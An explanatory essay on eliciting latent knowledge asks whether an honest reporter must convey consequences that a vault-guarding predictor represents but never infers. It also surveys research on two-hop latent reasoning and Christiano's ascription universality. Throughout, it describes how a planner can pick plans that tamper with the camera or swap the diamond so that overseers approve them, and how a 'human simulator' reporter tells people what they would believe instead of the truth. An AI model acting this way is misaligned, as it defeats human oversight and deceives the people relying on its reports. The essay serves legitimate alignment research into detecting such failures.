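# Must eliciting latent knowledge cover consequences a predictor never computed?

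## The vault example: what the predictor, the planner and the reporter do

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including things its questioners cannot check. Knowledge is latent when it is in a trained model's internal state and influences the model's output but does not appear in that output. A solution would matter most where people let a system choose actions whose effects they cannot follow, because what the system knows about those effects may be the best evidence available.

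The usual worry is that a system reaches a conclusion but does not report it. A system may also represent several facts that together imply a harm, without ever inferring the harm. Whether ELK should cover such a harm, and whether people could safely approve the system's actions if ELK did not, depends a lot on what each part of the system does.

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI safety. The report describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators, in the right combination, can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them.

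The system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions (a plan) and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that plan. The planner is a search procedure that proposes plans and ranks them by their predicted results. To set the standard for the ranking, people watch forecast videos and say how good each outcome looks. Another model learns to predict those judgements, and the planner looks for plans whose forecasts that model rates highly. Christiano and colleagues let the reader imagine a brute-force search over complete plans. They do not think the basic picture changes for a realistic system, which would alternate between acting and replanning and might guide its search with learned components, each of which would raise the ELK problem again.

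The last piece is the approval rule, by which people accept or reject a plan. In the simplest version of the vault example, they judge the plan only by the forecast and accept it if the predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal.

Many of the plans the planner finds are too complicated for a person to follow. One may foil the robbers, while another may swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The forecasts look the same, so the rule gives the plans the same score. Nothing in the system has to be malicious for this to happen, since the search keeps whatever scores well. More cameras would help somewhat, and Christiano and colleagues favour them, but they expect that a capable enough planner could get round any fixed set. They also dislike that the owner would be buying sensors to protect the diamond from the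 security system.

Their alternative is to ask the predictor questions. The predictor could hardly forecast correctly what a compromised camera will show without some information about the tampering, because after the tampering the picture no longer comes from the room. This is a good argument, but it covers only facts on which the forecast picture depends, and gives no reason to think that the predictor has computed anything else.

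To access the information, Christiano and colleagues attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which people train to answer their questions from the predictor's internal state. The approval rule now uses both the forecast and the reporter's answers. The owner can ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and reject the plan if the answer is "no", without having to understand how the theft would work.

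### The direct translator and the human simulator

The reporter is useful only if its answers are honest. Nobody can train it directly on the hard cases, because nobody knows the right answers to them. The obvious approach is to train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people understand everything that happens, so they can label the correct answers. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when the plans become too sophisticated for people to follow.

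Christiano and colleagues show why it might not. They suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which others. The people asking the questions have their own network, with different variables. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

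One possible reporter, the direct translator, maps the predictor's state into human concepts. It searches the points in space for the diamond and gives the human concept that matches its position. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the plan to work out what a person watching would believe. People are never wrong on the training questions, so both reporters give the same answers to them, and the training data provides no evidence for preferring the direct translator, which is the honest one.

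The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers once a theft becomes invisible. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest for proposed solutions, describes a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera, with a film of the room playing on it. He doubles his speed with each attempt, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. Very little about the world has changed since the ninth attempt, and the direct translator's answers hardly change either. The human simulator, which had been reporting the diamond missing, now reports it present because a viewer would no longer notice anything.

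The central difficulty in ARC's work on ELK is getting the translator rather than the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample to each of the main training strategies they try. If somebody solves this, the owner will have a reporter that faithfully translates what is in the predictor's state. It is much less obvious that a faithful translation must also convey what merely follows from that state.

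### Two thefts

In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the model predicts what the cameras will see over the next hour. Suppose that hour runs from 21:00 to 22:00.

In the camera case, a thief takes the diamond during the hour and puts a photograph of the room in front of the lens, quickly enough that no frame catches him. The forecast shows a diamond on a pedestal until 22:00. After the switch, every pixel depends on the photograph. If the photograph hung crooked or had a creased corner, an accurate forecast would have to show that. So the predictor's state must represent the photograph.

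Those later frames would look the same if the thief had put up his photograph and left the diamond where it was. This need not bother the owner much, because the forecast also depends on there being a thief in the room to put the photograph up, so the predictor has probably worked out what he does there. The owner can also ask the simpler question of whether the video shows what is actually happening in the room. Christiano and colleagues think an honest answer would be enough to keep people from choosing plans that tamper with the camera.

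The late theft case is a variation on ARC's set-up with no tampering in it. The camera works perfectly throughout, and the forecast, which again ends at 22:00, is correct in every frame. The predictor represents three facts:

1. At 21:50 the plan moves the bolts under the pedestal from the mains to a battery. The bolts need current to stay shut.
2. The battery lasts 20 minutes.
3. Thieves are in the room below, waiting for the bolts to open.

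The predictor represents each of these because each affects what the cameras show before 22:00. For example, a small lamp by the pedestal might change colour when the bolts switch to battery power, then blink more slowly as the charge drops, at a rate that depends on how long the battery lasts. The thieves' torch might throw a faint patch of light through a grille at the edge of the picture, and the patch stays still because they are waiting. A person would probably miss all of these details, but the predictor has to account for them to get the pixels right.

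At 22:10, twenty minutes after 21:50, the bolts open and the thieves take the diamond. The forecast video ends at 22:00, so none of its frames depend on the theft. If a guard walked in on the thieves at 22:05 and the diamond stayed safe all night, every frame would be the same. The predictor therefore gains no accuracy by working out that there will be a theft. Christiano and colleagues remark in passing that once the predictor has its video it "has no reason to think further". They are discussing which parts of the computation an honest reporter should draw on, not late thefts, but the remark applies here too. How often real models skip such a step is an empirical question, and the example requires only that it can happen.

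A longer forecast would reveal this theft, because the empty pedestal would then be on camera. But the same problem would arise for anything that happens ten minutes after the new forecast ends.

Now the owner, looking over the plan, asks: "Will the diamond be stolen tonight?"

The human simulator answers no, since a person who watched the video would see nothing wrong. The direct translator's answer is harder to determine. It finds the bolts, the battery and the thieves in the predictor's state, but no theft. In ARC's test case, the predictor infers a value for every variable in its network, so if the network had a variable for the diamond's position at 22:10, the translator could read the answer there. The late theft case supposes that there is no such variable. But translation is itself a computation, and a reporter that can scan every point in the vault for a diamond could presumably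 add 20 minutes to 21:50 and check whether anyone is waiting downstairs. Nothing in the setup rules this out, and the dispute is over whether ELK requires it.

The owner could also work out the consequence themselves by asking when the bolts go on battery, how long the battery lasts and who is in the room below. A direct translator would answer all three questions truthfully. This works if the owner already suspects the bolts. But a plan complicated enough to need an AI system will involve many components like that battery, and the owner has no particular reason to ask about this one.

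### Computed conclusions and uncomputed consequences

The two thefts differ in whether the predictor has computed the conclusion. A computed conclusion is a fact that the predictor's computation on this input tracks and uses. It tracks the fact if some internal feature varies with it, and it uses the fact if the output depends on that feature, so correlation alone is not enough. Christiano, in the abstract of a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, similarly describes latent knowledge as something a model builds up because it helps to achieve a low loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. His example is a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects in order to predict the next frame. ARC's informal criteria for knowledge include a similar condition, among others. The photograph in the camera case is a computed conclusion, and so is each of the three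 facts about the bolts, the battery and the thieves.

An uncomputed consequence is a fact that follows from what the predictor represents but that the predictor has not computed. The theft at 22:10 is an example, because the predictor represents all the facts needed to infer it but has not made the inference. This differs from ignorance, where the facts themselves are missing. If a second gang were on its way from another city and had no bearing on the cameras, the predictor might have no facts from which to infer its arrival, and further reasoning would not help.

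The word "follows" is a problem in that definition. Every theorem follows from its axioms, including those that mathematicians will need another century to prove, and it would be absurd to blame a reporter for failing to report everything that a predictor's state implies. The late theft case requires only one addition and a little common sense, so nobody can excuse the reporter's silence by saying the conclusion was out of reach. Harder cases will need some limit on how much reasoning we can fairly expect.

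*Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al*, a LessWrong post, suggested that eliciting an AI's answer to "are you planning to kill us?" would help a great deal. A commenter replied that this would miss all the "thoughts it does not think", much as a person who steps on a bug by accident never planned to kill it.

The limited guarantee is that the reporter hides no conclusion the predictor computed; it does not cover consequences the predictor never computed. In the camera case, it rules out a reporter that vouches for the picture, because that reporter is hiding the photograph. It rules out almost nothing in the late theft case, where the predictor reached no conclusion that could be hidden. A reporter that answers "no" to the owner's question arguably meets the guarantee as well as one that answers "the forecast does not settle that", though the second answer would be far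 more useful to the owner.

The first question is whether achieving ELK would guarantee the owner a "yes". The Alignment Research Center describes the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and "known by the model". The owner's question is straightforward and its answer is unambiguous by 22:10, so the only difficulty is whether that answer counts as "known".

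The other question is whether the owner may approve a plan based on a promise that does not cover the "yes". A "no" to the first question would leave this one open, because a research problem can reasonably have a narrow scope and a person can still be wrong to rely on a solution to it to protect a diamond. The owner also has to consider that the planner chose this plan from many others by how things look at 22:00, when a vault whose bolts have ten minutes of battery left looks as safe as any other.

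## How a model can represent the facts and not the harm that follows

The late theft case supposes that a predictor can represent the battery, the bolts and the thieves without representing the theft. Training mostly builds computations that lower the error on the training data, and it does not automatically give a model a general tendency to draw conclusions from the facts it represents. The model may therefore miss a danger that a person with the same facts in mind would probably see at once.

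### Why training leaves inferences undrawn

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. For the vault's predictor, the loss is the sum of the differences between the forecast frames and the frames the camera recorded from 21:00 to 22:00. Suppose an internal feature stands for "the diamond is gone at 22:10" and no forecast frame depends on it. Changing the feature then leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the feature is zero. Training on this hour of footage therefore does not push the model to build the feature or make it accurate.

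Language models have a milder version of the problem. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that the usual training loss scores only the answer, so a model does equally well whether it memorised the answer or worked it out from two separate facts. The late theft case is worse because there is no answer to score.

This argument is about one hour of footage, but training uses many. On another night the bolts may have opened on camera at 21:40, and training on that footage would favor a model that can tell when a battery will run out. Because the same parameters process both nights, the predictor might learn a general routine for working out when any battery will run out, and run it in the late theft case too, where it affects no frame. The result would not be a computed conclusion in the sense used here, because the forecast would not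 use it, but a reporter could still find it in the predictor's state. This is probably the best reason to doubt that capable models fail to draw many simple inferences.

The main argument against such a routine is the amount of computation it would take. A network does a limited amount of computation on each input, so whatever it uses on the bolts at 22:10 is not available for the shadows at 21:55. There are also many possible combinations of facts. A predictor that represents 1,000 facts could combine them in 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Inferring the theft requires one set of three: when the battery takes over, how long it lasts and who is downstairs. Almost all the other sets are of no interest to anyone, and a loss that only compares pixels provides no information about which ones the owner would care about.

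The model may also store the facts in parts of the network where it never combines them. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is a stack of blocks that information passes through in one direction. Balesni and colleagues use the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" To answer it in a single pass, the model has to retrieve John Lennon and then use him to retrieve Yoko Ono. If the fact about the song is in block 20 and the fact about the marriage is in block 10, the model identifies Lennon only after it has passed the block where it could look up his wife. In the vault, one part of the predictor might handle the lamp and another the patch of light at the grille, and the predictor can make its forecast without the two parts exchanging information.

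But the order of the blocks can't be the whole explanation. If a model scattered its facts at random, about half of all pairs would be in a usable order, and more if it kept several copies. Balesni and colleagues also trained a model so that the song-type facts went into layers 0–12 and the marriage-type facts into layers 12–24, and it still failed to combine them. They speculate that a model learns to represent Lennon in a form suited to giving his name as an answer, which may not work for looking up another fact about him.

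### Where the late theft case breaks off

A person would reason through the late theft case in roughly this order:

| Step | What it affects on camera before 22:00 | Does the predictor represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bolts switch to the battery at 21:50 | The colour of the lamp | Yes |
| The battery lasts 20 minutes | How quickly the blinking slows | Yes |
| Thieves are waiting in the room below | The still patch of light at the grille | Yes |
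| **The battery is empty at 22:10** | Nothing | **No: the missing inference** |
| The bolts open at 22:10 | Nothing | No |
| The thieves take the diamond | Nothing | No |

The missing inference is that the charge, full at 21:50, runs out 20 minutes later, at 22:10. The predictor comes quite close to it. The lamp blinks more slowly as the charge drops, so the predictor has to track the charge from full at 21:50 to about half at 22:00. Ten more minutes of the same calculation would bring the charge to zero, but the predictor doesn't need to continue because the video ends at 22:00.

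The predictor can also represent the thieves' intentions without predicting the theft. It may well represent their hope that the bolts will open, since that hope explains why their torch stays still, but thieves can have the same hope on a night when the bolts stay shut.

### Logical omniscience

Under the standard idealisation of knowledge in philosophy, the late theft case could not occur. The idealisation comes from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, whose founding text is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In the usual version, an agent knows that p if p is true in every possible world that the agent's information leaves open. Suppose the agent also knows that p implies q. Then every one of those worlds contains both p and "p implies q", so every one of them contains q, and the agent knows that q. With Kp for "the agent knows that p", the principle is:

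K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq)

Logicians say that an agent's knowledge is closed under logical consequence when the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, however long the proof. Such an agent also knows every theorem of the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* calls this the problem of logical omniscience and treats it as the main complaint against the field, because no finite reasoner knows all this.

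If the predictor were logically omniscient, it would know that the bolts open at 22:10 as soon as it knew when the battery took over, how long it lasts and what the bolts need. To infer the theft, it would also need to know that nobody interrupts the thieves. It would leave no consequence of its facts uncomputed, so the limited guarantee would cover them all.

Hintikka himself warned that someone who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q", especially when the statements are complicated. He first responded by changing the vocabulary. He thought that a person who knows the axioms of a theory but denies some remote theorem is not irrational, and called the denial "indefensible" instead. Critics objected that this word blames a proposition for the person's limited powers of reasoning. In 1978 he proposed letting agents treat as possible some worlds that contain a contradiction they have not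 noticed. A predictor of this kind would treat as possible a world where the battery ran out at 22:10 and the bolts, which need its current to stay shut, were still shut at 22:15.

The most useful response to the late theft case is Levesque's distinction between explicit beliefs, which an agent actually holds, and implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from them. He drew it in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) while looking for a better account of belief for AI systems that store and reason with knowledge. Logical omniscience is harmless as an assumption about implicit belief, but explicit belief needs a different logic. Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* builds on this by requiring that an agent be aware of something to believe it explicitly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agents on this approach need not compute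 their implicit knowledge and can't be held responsible for answering questions that depend on it. But this is a convention about how to read a formula, and the owner of a diamond might reasonably want more from a reporter.

In these terms, the predictor's three facts are roughly explicit and the theft is implicit, but the terms don't fit exactly. Anyone can look up whether a sentence is in a database, but establishing that a neural network has computed a fact as a conclusion takes some investigation. The predictor also doesn't quite lack awareness, because a predictor trained on many burglaries presumably has the concept of theft and just hasn't applied it to 22:10.

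### Models that have both facts and miss the answer

The closest evidence on how often real models do not draw such inferences comes from testing language models on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts connected by a shared person or thing. In the question about *Imagine*, that link is Lennon. Researchers check that the model can state each fact separately, then ask the combined question and require an immediate answer with no written steps.

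In 2022, Press and colleagues found the resulting shortfall in the GPT-3 family, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and named it the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples where a model gets both single steps right but the combined question wrong. The paper confirms the gap in newer models, including Llama 3.

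The gap between models' accuracy on single-hop questions and on combined ones varies a lot between tests. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains. Each model answered 19 or 20 of the questions for each hop correctly, but only 11 to 14 of the combined ones. A typical mistake was to give the middle link as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, as if the model had stopped after one step. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found a smaller gap, with models failing the combined question in up to 18% of the cases where they had answered both sub-questions correctly.

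A correct answer can also mislead, because the model may not have worked out the intermediate fact. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer correctly just because her name and "United States" often appear together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of the success on ordinary two-hop questions.

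To rule out memory, Balesni and colleagues made up 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing, and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models learned these facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, their accuracy was at chance level. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the right city was hardly more probable than a random city from another question, so the output showed no trace of the inference.

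In the same study, Llama 3 8B did combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, a fictional person's favourite programming language might be Scala, and the question would be who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have answered about 64% of the combined questions correctly, but it answered only about 20%.

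More recent models do better. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, wrote questions that combine facts models already know, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", and chose combinations that a model was unlikely to have memorised. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro fell to 34% on three-hop questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34% with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. The numbers were irrelevant to the answer, but without them it scored only 46% on two hops and 18% on three. The model seems to have missed some inferences because it did too little computation.

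*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) has the strictest check that a model knows the separate facts. It built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept a chain in a model's test only if the model answered every single-fact question in it correctly. It tested 15 open models with written reasoning switched off. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answering from memory, got 37–64% of the questions that chained two facts correct, and at most 12% of those that chained four or more.

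When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same three models correctly answered at least 94% of the questions up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi got 29% and the other two were at chance. This condition is closer to the vault, because the predictor's facts about the battery and the thieves also come from its input and concern one particular night. The results up to three hops suggest that a capable predictor could easily combine three such facts if its task required it.

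However, having the facts in the input is not always enough. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required combining one of each. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, the best models were right only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Detkov and colleagues found a similar weakness in much larger models. They listed the connections in a random network of 50–60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain, since the model also has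 to rule out points directly connected to the given one. The predictor's task is arguably harder than either of these, because nothing in its input indicates that the facts about the battery and the thieves belong together.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of what training rewards. Zhang and Chen designed transformers that run the input through the same layers twice and pass the middle link from the first run to the second. When they trained these models only on the answers, two of the three designs answered almost all of the two-hop questions, including ones whose middle link had appeared in no two-hop training example. When they trained the models to predict every token in the text, which is how language models normally learn, accuracy on those questions rose and then fell, even though the models could still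 recall both facts. The data are synthetic, but the models lost an inference they had already learned to make while training on a broader prediction task continued.

### What the tests leave open

A wrong answer is weaker evidence than an inspection of the model's internal state, because some part of the model may have worked out the conclusion without it reaching the output. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier inspections in which the model had correctly retrieved the middle link but its later layers often made no use of it. A test of answers alone cannot distinguish this from a model that never retrieved the link. Balesni and colleagues cite a more positive result from 2025, in which Lindsey and others traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found real two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts. To establish that the predictor never inferred the theft, somebody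 would have to look inside it, and even then they might miss the inference by looking in the wrong place.

The experiments may also be too artificial. Balesni and colleagues warn that facts researchers add to a finished model may behave differently from facts it learned in its original training. They also doubt that trivia represents the reasoning that matters most for safety well, since the relevant facts there may be in the prompt or especially prominent in the model. None of these studies tested a model that forecasts video.

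All of these tests ask a question, which is their biggest difference from the late theft case. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" identifies the two facts to combine, and the model is rewarded for combining them. The predictor gets no such hint while it forecasts the hour up to 22:00, so it might not infer the theft even if it could answer every question in these tests correctly. The owner's question, "Will the diamond be stolen tonight?", also provides a hint. If it triggers the missing calculation and the answer is "yes", the owner learns something true and important, but the system may not have worked it out until the owner asked.

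## What eliciting latent knowledge promises

If the owner's question prompts the system to work out the theft, ELK may require it to answer "yes". If the system never does the calculation and answers "no", ELK may have failed. Whether either is true depends on the exact wording of the problem, which Christiano and colleagues set out in an appendix as a comparison between two models.

One is the unaligned benchmark, the system people would have trained if they had ignored the problem altogether. In the vault, this is the predictor on its own. The other takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs, but after producing its forecast it can also answer a question in ordinary language. In the vault, this is the predictor with a reporter attached. To solve ELK, somebody has to find a way of training the answering model, with a similar amount of computation, so that it meets three conditions:

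1. It runs in a similar time to the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is similar to the benchmark's.
3. When somebody does, it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer.

The quotation marks around "knows" are in the original. The conditions on time and loss matter because people may not use a safe system that is much slower or less accurate than an unsafe one. They also limit how much the reporter can work out for itself. Adding 20 minutes to 21:50 would take almost no time, but checking every combination of three facts for every plan might slow the system down a lot. The conditions set only an upper limit, though, and don't require the reporter to use the time it has.

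The condition on answers is weaker than requiring them to be true, since a model with a false belief can report it and still comply. The condition applies to what the whole answering model, including the reporter, knows when it answers. If the owner's question prompts a calculation showing that the thieves get the diamond, the model then knows that "no" is the worse answer and must not give it. If the question doesn't prompt that calculation, the model may answer "no". Two reporters attached to the same predictor could therefore give opposite answers about the theft and both comply, if only one of them did the calculation.

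There may be another way to rule out the "no". The condition compares an answer with any other answer, including "the forecast does not settle that". A model that represents its own lack of information about 22:10 arguably knows that admitting this is better than a flat "no". But Christiano and colleagues do not discuss such a case, and their account of knowledge deals with facts about the outside world, so the owner would have only weak grounds for complaint.

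### Whether translation includes inference

Christiano and colleagues generally describe an honest reporter as one that draws on work the predictor has already done. One of their examples, set in the Game of Life, is less clear about this. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor holds a probability distribution over entire histories of the grid. The people asking questions know nothing about cells and think about larger objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. One sample question is where an object seen at step 30 will be at step 34.

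The intended reporter adds up the probability of every history that has the right pattern of cells in the right place at the right time. In the pseudocode, the predictor has already written out each history, so the reporter only has to look up the frame for step 34. But the accompanying text describes the histories as initial conditions "simulated forwards". If a predictor stored only those initial conditions, the reporter would have to run the rules itself, and Christiano and colleagues would apparently still count that as translation. So a reporter would be allowed to add 20 minutes to 21:50, although they never say it has to.

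They also consider a predictor that makes logical deductions, perhaps using heuristics to choose which deduction to make next. They expect ELK to need no special technique here, because a direct translator that understands the predictor's language could translate each deduced statement. They do not discuss deductions that the heuristics skip, which would include the theft at 22:10.

### Seven marks of knowledge

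Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of knowledge. They test ideas with a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a case where it would produce a bad answer. The breaker must also show that the model knew better. They list seven informal signs that it did, and regard a case with all seven as strong evidence that the proposal has failed.

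Four of the marks concern the question and the model's general understanding. The question must be plainly about something in the world, both in this case and in the relevant training examples. The two answers must be very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, for example, the gap between them must be large compared with the uncertainty about that quantity. The fact must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must understand how people talk about the fact well enough to discuss hypothetical cases. That understanding must also be good enough for it to answer correctly, when doing so lowers its loss, in cases people can judge for themselves.

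Both vault cases meet these four marks. In the camera case, the clearest question is whether the video shows what is happening in the room. In the late theft case, the observable effect is an empty pedestal. It appears only after the forecast ends, but the mark doesn't limit when the effect must appear.

The remaining marks concern the loss, and they separate the two cases. One is that the fact matters to the loss, meaning that the best forecast would have been different if the fact had been different. In the camera case, without the photograph, the camera would film a thief and an empty pedestal. In the late theft case, the footage would be the same even if a guard stopped the thieves at 22:05.

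Another mark requires a feature of the model's computation that robustly correlates with the fact and lowers the loss because of that correlation. In the late theft case, the features for the bolts, the battery and the thieves together do correlate with a theft, because on a night when all three are present the diamond will probably be stolen. But these features lower the loss by tracking the lamp and the patch of light, and they would lower it just as much if thefts never followed.

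The last mark requires that, on this particular input, the feature makes the forecast score better in the real world than it would in a world where the other answer was right. This excludes a model that usually tracks covered lenses but got tonight's frames right by luck.

| Mark | Camera case: "Does the video show what is happening in the room?" | Late theft case: "Will the diamond be stolen tonight?" |
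|---|---|---|
| The question is plainly about the world | Yes | Yes |
| The two answers are very different | Yes | Yes |
| The fact has effects that people can observe and understand | Yes | Yes, but only after 22:00 |
| The model understands how people talk about the fact | Assumed | Assumed |
| The fact matters to the loss | Yes: without the photograph, the frames would show the thief | No: if a guard stops the theft at 22:05, every frame is the same |
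| A feature tracks the fact and thereby lowers the loss | Yes: the feature for the photograph | No: the relevant features lower the loss by tracking other things |
| That feature improves the forecast on this input | Yes | No |

Whether the theft matters to the loss depends on how we imagine the diamond staying safe. The answer was "no" because we imagined a guard walking in. If the battery lasts an hour instead, the lamp blinks differently before 22:00, the original forecast is wrong, and the theft seems to matter after all. Christiano and colleagues allow this reading, since they ask only for "a coherent sense" in which the best output depends on the fact.

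Adding the guard is the better test because it changes the theft and nothing before it. The longer battery changes a fact that the predictor has already computed, so the higher loss shows only that the predictor was tracking the battery. If that comparison counted, a model would be tracking almost every later effect of anything it represents. The late theft case would still fail the mark about features, because the predictor's reward for representing the battery comes from the lamp.

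### Why failing the marks does not prove ignorance

Christiano and colleagues say that the marks are not necessary conditions for knowledge, and that they do not know how to check for the marks in an arbitrary situation. The marks are meant to help a breaker establish a failure. If a case lacks some of them, the breaker has not established a failure, but the model may still have known.

One example is the predictor whose general battery routine calculates that the battery will be empty at 22:10, although no frame depends on the result. Most people would say this predictor knows when the battery will be empty, yet the three marks about the loss fail here for the same reason as before. People know many things that make no difference to what they are doing at the moment, so it would be odd if knowledge had to be useful.

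In the late theft case, the stipulation that no part of the predictor's computation has worked out the theft is stronger evidence of its ignorance than the marks, which are not enough on their own. If we accept that stipulation, the only reason left to say the predictor knows about the theft is that the theft follows from what it represents. By that reasoning, the predictor would be logically omniscient, meaning it would know everything that follows from what it represents.

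Having all seven marks is not conclusive either. Christiano and colleagues allow that the model might still not really have known, and that the builder would then have to argue the point. They say human judgement is the final arbiter and admit that this is unsatisfying.

### What the restriction to narrow questions adds

Christiano and colleagues aim mainly at what they call narrow elicitation. They want answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was happening in the world. They exclude disputes about definitions, such as whether a bioengineered object counts as a strawberry, and they do not expect the model to teach people new concepts.

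This restriction doesn't exclude the late theft. The owner understands what a theft is, and anyone who understood the bolts, the battery and the thieves would answer "yes" without hesitation. If ELK doesn't cover the theft, it is because of the condition about knowledge.

But their explanation of what they want from narrow elicitation does count against the late theft. They say their core interest is the causal history behind a picture in which people look safe. In the ordinary history, the people are safe and a working camera recorded them. Alternatively, the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people might be actors, or machines built to look human. Such scenes look normal only because somebody put in extra work to make them so. Above all, ELK should tell the ordinary history apart from these alternatives.

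The camera case is one of the alternatives, and the photograph is the extra work. In the late theft case, the ordinary history is true. The forecast shows a diamond on the pedestal because one is there and the camera works. A reporter that reported this to the owner would meet the key requirement without mentioning the bolts.

The reporter must still sometimes assemble facts that the predictor does not represent explicitly. Another of their examples is an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no notion of a lasting object. If somebody asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago, the reporter should say "yes" if it is, but not if someone has secretly swapped it for a copy. This case differs from the theft at 22:10 because the sameness of the chair explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, whereas the theft explains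 nothing that the camera records before 22:00.

Christiano and colleagues also set aside some dangers that have not yet had any effect. They would not ask the AI to report that a person's neurons are full of tiny machines that could alter their firing but are doing little now, because the person may lack the concepts to understand such a report. A person could understand a report about a bolt on a 20-minute battery. Still, the example shows that they do not expect narrow elicitation to reveal every danger already in place.

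They nonetheless think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. In their rough plan, a person uses the model's answers to judge what happens to them over the next 24 hours, such as whether they get fed. The person leaves longer-term judgements to a later self, or to someone else they trust, who does the same for the following day. The AI has to predict what all these people would say, so the plan assumes that it can reason about people and the future to a minimum standard, as well as answer honestly. A predictor that stops at 22:00 would not meet that standard, even if its reporter were honest.

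### Ascription universality

Before the ELK report, Christiano proposed a more demanding standard in his essay *Towards formalizing universality*. He tried to define what it would take for an overseer to be better informed than any computation it oversees. He called this property ascription universality, partly to signal that the definition is preliminary.

We find out what the overseer believes by asking it. An arbitrary computation may not answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If a program plays chess, we can assume that it wants to win and infer from its moves which positions it thinks are good. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327 and would have output 0 had that number been composite, we can say it knows the number is prime. The overseer's beliefs have to be at least as good as those that any such method ascribes to the computation.

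The essay never defines "reasonable" exactly, but its main idea is that the ascription must not do the "hard work" itself. For example, if a program answers "yes" to everything, we should not credit it with a belief in every theorem we ask about, because we would be the ones doing the mathematics.

Christiano then has to say what it means for one set of beliefs to be better than another. He can't require the overseer to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact will shift some of its other beliefs in the wrong direction. Instead, he looks at both sets of beliefs from an observer's point of view. Write E for the observer's expectations, E_A for the overseer's and E_C for those we ascribe to the computation. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about E_A and E_C,

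E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

An overseer dominates a computation if, whatever the observer learns about the overseer's and the computation's beliefs, the observer's estimate of X equals what the observer expects the overseer's estimate to be. For example, if the observer learns that the overseer's estimate is about 10 and the computation's is about 50, the observer's estimate is about 10. A family of overseers whose resources grow with the complexity of the computation they face is ascription universal if it dominates every computation.

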